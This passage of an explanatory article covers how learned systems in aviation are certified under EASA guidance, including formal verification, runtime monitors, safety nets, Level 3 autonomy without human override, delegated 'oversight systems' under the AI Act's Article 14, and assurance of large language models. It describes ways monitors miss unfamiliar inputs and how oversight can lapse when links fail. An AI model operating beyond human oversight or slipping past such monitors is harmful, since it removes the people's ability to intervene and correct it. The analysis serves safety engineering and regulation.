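Engineers have also looked for evidence that does not depend on sampling, such as formal verification, which proves mathematically what a network does over a whole region of inputs. The Reluplex proofs for ACAS Xu are an example. Arthur Clavière of Collins Aerospace presents a way to use formal verification to bound generalization error for networks with few inputs, each within a known range. The method divides the input space into parts. In each part, a verifier can calculate limits on the network's output and compare them with the correct values. Where the limits are too loose, the method divides that part again. The resulting error bound holds for every input in the region, so it does not need a confidence level.

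This could work for a network that replaces a known calculation, as the one in Embraer's runway overrun system seems to. It cannot work for a camera image with a million pixels, because splitting each pixel's range in two gives 2 to the power of 1,000,000 parts. There is also no formula for the correct answer. Engineers can still prove local properties, for example that no slight change in brightness makes the detector lose the runway in one particular image, but each image needs its own proof. In Issue 02, EASA called formal methods promising for robustness but limited, in current research, to such local evaluations.

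EASA prefers real-world test data, but it allows networks that replace a calculation to be tested entirely on outputs from a high-fidelity model. This gives these networks another advantage, because engineers can easily generate millions of cases. The tests show that the network agrees with the original model, so any error in that model remains.

A runtime monitor addresses the assumption about operating conditions. It checks each input and raises an alert, or hands over to another function, when the input lies outside the domain. When the inputs are a few measured quantities, this takes little more than a range check. With images, the monitor has to judge whether a picture is unfamiliar. It can miss unfamiliar pictures, which leaves the network's output unchecked, or reject ordinary ones, in which case pilots lose the function when they need it and may stop trusting it.

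A system can be designed to tolerate some errors. For example, a safety net is a backup that takes over where engineers cannot show that the network is correct. In collision avoidance, this backup could be the original table entries for the encounters in which the network gives different advice. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* studies this approach on HCAS and VCAS, open-source approximations of real collision avoidance systems, but covers only part of their operating ranges. The runway detector has no such table, so its backup would need a different source of information, such as satellite navigation.

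Suppose the detector gives a wrong position on one approach in 1,000, and a second system fails to catch the error on one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both occur on one approach in a million. But if the second system also uses a camera, and a low sun causes half of each system's failures, on the same approaches, both fail on at least one in 2,000. EASA asks applicants to set requirements for independence, but it does not yet let them use such arrangements to lower the assurance level of items inside a learned component.

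### American and European approaches

EASA organises its evidence by stage of the W-shaped development process, with objectives for each. Daedalean says its research project with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) evaluated whether this process could meet the FAA's intent and included flight tests of the landing system. The project led to a 140-page report in 2022.

American researchers have also explored an argument built on three "overarching properties" (intent, correctness and innocuity), using a neural network for runway alignment as an example. Intent means that the specified behaviour is what people want. Correctness means that the system behaves as specified in foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the system beyond what the specification requires does no unacceptable harm. This approach gives applicants more freedom to choose their evidence,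 but they have to construct more of the argument themselves.

Both approaches could use much of the same evidence. A reviewed operational design domain would support intent, and test results would support correctness. With the joint standard from WG-114 and G-34, manufacturers may not have to arrange that evidence twice. Innocuity is still hard to show under either approach, as the traffic cone example suggests.

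## What stands in the way of large models and of flight without human oversight?

Learning assurance works best for a system with one narrow task, which a large language model doesn't have. The rules EASA has proposed so far rely on a person being able to step in, but a Level 3 aircraft may have nobody who can. Proposed Issue 03, EASA's June 2026 draft guidance, addresses both cases, but no proposed rule covers either. Flight without human oversight also faces a legal obstacle, because the EU's AI Act calls for people to oversee high-risk AI while it operates.

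### Article 14 and Soudain's question mark

In his 2024 slides, Soudain divides Level 3 into human-AI supervision (3A) and unsupervised automation (3B). He marks autonomous AI with a question mark and the note "future work if considered acceptable" for high-risk AI in aviation under Article 14 of the AI Act. He therefore treats the limit on autonomous AI as at least partly a legal question, and leaves it open.

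Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice odd behaviour, guard against relying on the system automatically, override its output, and stop it. The measures should suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, notes that built-in constraints and mechanisms to guide the overseer are required only "where appropriate", which suggests that lawmakers did not intend to impose them on every high-risk system.

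The requirement also applies indirectly to aircraft. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that new aviation rules on AI take account of the requirements for high-risk systems. EASA therefore has to turn Article 14 into aviation rules, and probably has some freedom in how it does so.

Soudain spoke about unsupervised systems more directly in 2021, when 3A meant that a human could override the system and 3B meant that nobody could. "None of these cases will fully escape human oversight," he said in Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, explaining that full oversight of the design phase was mandatory at every level. He added that 3B would require "extremely powerful safety and security analyses" and an ethics-based assessment. But Article 14 concerns oversight while the system is in use, and approving a drone's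 software before it flies does not provide that.

At the time, EASA planned to issue Level 3 guidance in 2024 and final rules by 2028, but the guidance came out two years late, as a draft. In its roadmap, the agency projected that large airliners might fly fully autonomously by 2035. Patrick Ky, then EASA's executive director, told Aviation Week that air taxis would be an easier start because they are smaller and carry fewer passengers.

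### Who holds authority at Level 3

EASA says that in Level 3 operations the human user may be "either remotely present, or not present". According to mefby's summary of the draft's opening chapters, the human at Level 2B can override the system at any moment and is still mostly responsible, while at Level 3 the system has full authority to make decisions and carry them out. At Level 3A a person safeguards the system from a distance and can step in when alerted, but no person is involved at Level 3B.

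According to mefby, the draft proposes two kinds of oversight to satisfy Article 14. With remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" emulates a watchful human. Remote oversight seems to fit 3A, and delegated oversight 3B.

Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with the law, because an oversight system is not a natural person. EASA could argue that people still oversee the aircraft through the system, since they choose its rules and review its records. An opponent could reply that nobody can stop the aircraft during the flight.

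### A drone that loses its link

Suppose a drone carries blood samples from an island to a hospital on the mainland. A neural network plans its route and picks emergency landing sites from camera images. One operator on shore supervises 20 such drones.

While the radio link works, this is 3A with remote oversight. A headwind drains the battery, so the drone picks a field to land in and alerts the operator. The operator looks at the image, sees children at the edge of the field, and sends the drone to another one.

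This works only if the operator is free when an alert arrives. If each of 20 drones raises an alert every ten hours and each alert takes three minutes, the operator gets two alerts an hour and is busy 10% of the time. But a storm that reaches all the drones together could produce 20 alerts in five minutes, and the operator could handle only one or two of them in that time. The drone also has to detect when it needs help. A network that mistakes a traffic cone for a helicopter may assign the same confidence to that answer as to a correct one, in which case the drone raises no alert.

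If the link fails, nobody can override the drone, so it operates as a 3B system for the rest of the flight, whatever level its developer declared. Many drones already handle a lost link with a fixed rule, such as flying home or landing at once, which engineers can assure as ordinary software. But this drone lacks the battery to fly home, and landing at once could put it on a road. A developer would want the network to have authority in cases like this.

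Under delegated oversight, a second computer with its own sensors would check the network's choice. It might compare the field with a map of permitted sites, calculate whether the battery will last, and use a heat-sensing camera to look for people. If the choice failed a check, the second computer would take over and fly the aircraft to the nearest site that engineers had approved beforehand.

The map and battery checks are conventional software that would reject a motorway but would not detect a crowd in a permitted field. Recognising people in heat images probably takes another neural network, which needs its own learning assurance. A simple overseer is therefore easier to certify but misses much of what a person would see, and matching a person takes a learned system that must itself be assured.

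Someone also has to be held responsible for a bad landing, but an operator with no link to the aircraft could not have prevented it. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that regulators ask who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but does not answer the question. Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong, writing in the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026), argues that aviation must certify intelligent machines and also define the authority under which they operate.

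### Why a frozen language model is hard to assure

Freezing a large language model is simple if the applicant can keep an exact copy of its weights, but the other requirements of learning assurance are difficult to meet. EASA (2025) reported that the Lufthansa Group had investigated a troubleshooting assistant based on such a model. An assistant of this kind might answer mechanics' questions about a hydraulic leak, for example.

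The airline did not train the model and cannot inspect the vast body of text that the developer used. It therefore cannot say how the developer selected and labelled the data, or trace the data to their sources. It also cannot tell whether the training text included its test questions, in which case the model might score well by recalling the answers.

The airline can get around part of this by testing. If mechanics write 3,000 new questions after the model's release and the frozen model answers them all correctly, the result supports the claim that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000, just as it would for a runway detector. This holds only if the questions are a fair sample of what mechanics will ask in service.

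That is difficult to show, because free text has no equivalent of the runway detector's ranges for brightness and distance. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ possible 20-word questions. Most are nonsense, but nobody has a good way to divide the sensible ones into groups and check that the tests include at least one from each. A mechanic may misspell a part, describe two faults at once, or ask about an aircraft that the airline does not fly.

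Yann Pequignot of Université Laval, who was on a 2024 panel with Soudain, made a similar point in slides published with Faggella's *AI Forces Impacting the Future of Aviation*. He said that a model behaves unpredictably in situations very different from its training data. He also listed conditions that make this easier to manage, including a clearly specified task, clear evaluation metrics and representative data. A general-purpose model meets none of these conditions until someone gives it a narrower task.

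The output is open-ended too. An assessor can measure the error in a runway position, but experts have to grade each answer about a leak, and they may disagree. Such an answer may be right but omit a warning, or give a tightening torque for a different version of the part. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper from the European and international pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA, gives a related warning about systems that offer "made-up solutions" without making this clear to the user.

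A developer could avoid much of this by limiting the assistant to choosing pages from the approved manual and displaying them unchanged. The output would then be one of a finite number of pages, and an assessor could count the wrong choices. The mechanic would lose the written explanation but could still ask questions in ordinary language.

For tools used inside approved organisations, EASA suggests a different way to set the amount of evidence. A tool needs qualification, which is formal evidence that it is fit for its use, if staff rely on its output unchecked. It may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies the output. A mechanic who looks up every suggested step in the manual would provide that check, but may stop doing so after 200 correct answers in a row. The tool would then be in use with neither qualification nor full verification.

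### Off-the-shelf models and general intelligence

According to mefby, the draft explicitly includes large language models and allows applicants to use off-the-shelf models, which come already trained. Strict limits on criticality apply to these off-the-shelf models, and the applicant must carefully evaluate their performance. mefby does not give the assurance levels that these limits permit.

An applicant who cannot inspect a model's training data has to rely more on tests, and a practical number of tests can support only a modest claim about reliability. Such a model therefore suits functions in which an error does little harm.

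The draft excludes artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do any kind of job, because it "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". The guidance covers AI built for specific jobs in defined contexts. mefby doesn't report a fuller argument, but one follows from how learning assurance works. If a model's intended function is to do anything, anywhere, nobody can write the requirements or decide which conditions the tests must cover.

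This exclusion depends on what the applicant wants approved, so a very capable model could still be in scope as a search tool for manuals. But it would keep its other abilities after installation, and an assessor would have to ask whether any of them could cause harm, which is the same innocuity question applied to a much larger model.

### How much authority people should keep

In September 2025, EASA published a survey of aviation professionals across Europe. The agency presented eight hypothetical uses of AI and measured respondents' comfort, trust and acceptance. Average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, and about two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one scenario. Respondents' main concerns were the limits of AI performance, data protection, accountability and safety, and they also feared that people would lose skills. A strong majority wanted robust regulation and supervision.

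The two-thirds figure is a poor measure of how unpopular a typical scenario was. If each of these people rejected one scenario, the average rejection rate was about 8%, and if each rejected four, it was about 33%. In its announcement, EASA also gives no sample size and does not explain how it recruited respondents, so the results are weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

Commenting on the survey, Soudain said that AI offers "tremendous opportunities" but that "trust is critical". He called for a balanced framework to ensure the highest level of safety while encouraging innovation and competitiveness. ECA and IFALPA are wary of regulators' focus on trust. They think trust should result from transparency, thorough certification and training, and that trying to foster it as a branding exercise would make systems less safe.

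The associations want AI to present pilots with options, never a fixed outcome, and to show how it selected those options and its level of confidence. They want the pilot to choose among the options, start any action, and be able to override automation that relies on AI.

They argue that people can improvise in situations nobody foresaw, whereas an AI system may stop responding at the edge of its operational design domain. They also argue that as long as pilots are accountable for the outcome, they need a matching degree of control. If authority is shared and liability is unclear, people may act to avoid blame. A pilot who doubts a system's advice to divert, for instance, might follow it anyway because refusing would be harder to defend afterwards.

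These demands would rule out more than Level 3, since a Level 2 system can act automatically while a human watches. FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in a contest at EASA's 2026 conference, is closer to what the associations want. Ryan describes it as a cockpit system that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty, and its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the pilot remains the decision-maker.

The argument from accountability seems stronger than the argument from competence, which assumes a pilot who is alert, informed and in practice. EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. If automation does most of the flying, pilots get less practice at taking over, which is the loss of skill the survey respondents feared.

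### Credit for making flight safer

Supporters of automation point to the accident record. Kinh Tieu of Acubed, an Airbus innovation centre, spoke on the same panel as Soudain and showed that fatal accident rates had fallen with each generation of aircraft. In the slides, Tieu called automation "a key contributor". The falling rates are good evidence for conventional automation with pilots on board, although engines, training and traffic control improved over the same decades. They are much weaker evidence for learned systems flying without people.

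EASA accepts that some AI applications have a demonstrable safety benefit, and the draft would let applicants claim credit for it. mefby explains that certification has traditionally covered what happens when a system fails and ignored the accidents it might prevent. Suppose a fleet of light aircraft would have ten mid-air collisions without a traffic detector. The detector prevents six of them, but its false alarms startle pilots into one new collision. The total falls to five, but a traditional assessment would count only the collision the detector caused.

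Under the proposal, a demonstrated net benefit could lower the required assurance level by one step, for example from C to D. EASA would not allow this for the most catastrophic failure conditions or below a set floor, and a dedicated governance board at the agency would judge each case.

The applicant would be using an estimate of the detector's performance to justify producing less evidence about that performance. If the estimate is wrong, and the detector prevents only two collisions and causes two, it has no benefit, and the lower assurance level makes it less likely that anyone finds out before approval. Shadow operations, in which the detector runs without informing the crew, could show how many aircraft it spots and how often it raises a false alarm, but not how pilots would respond to one.
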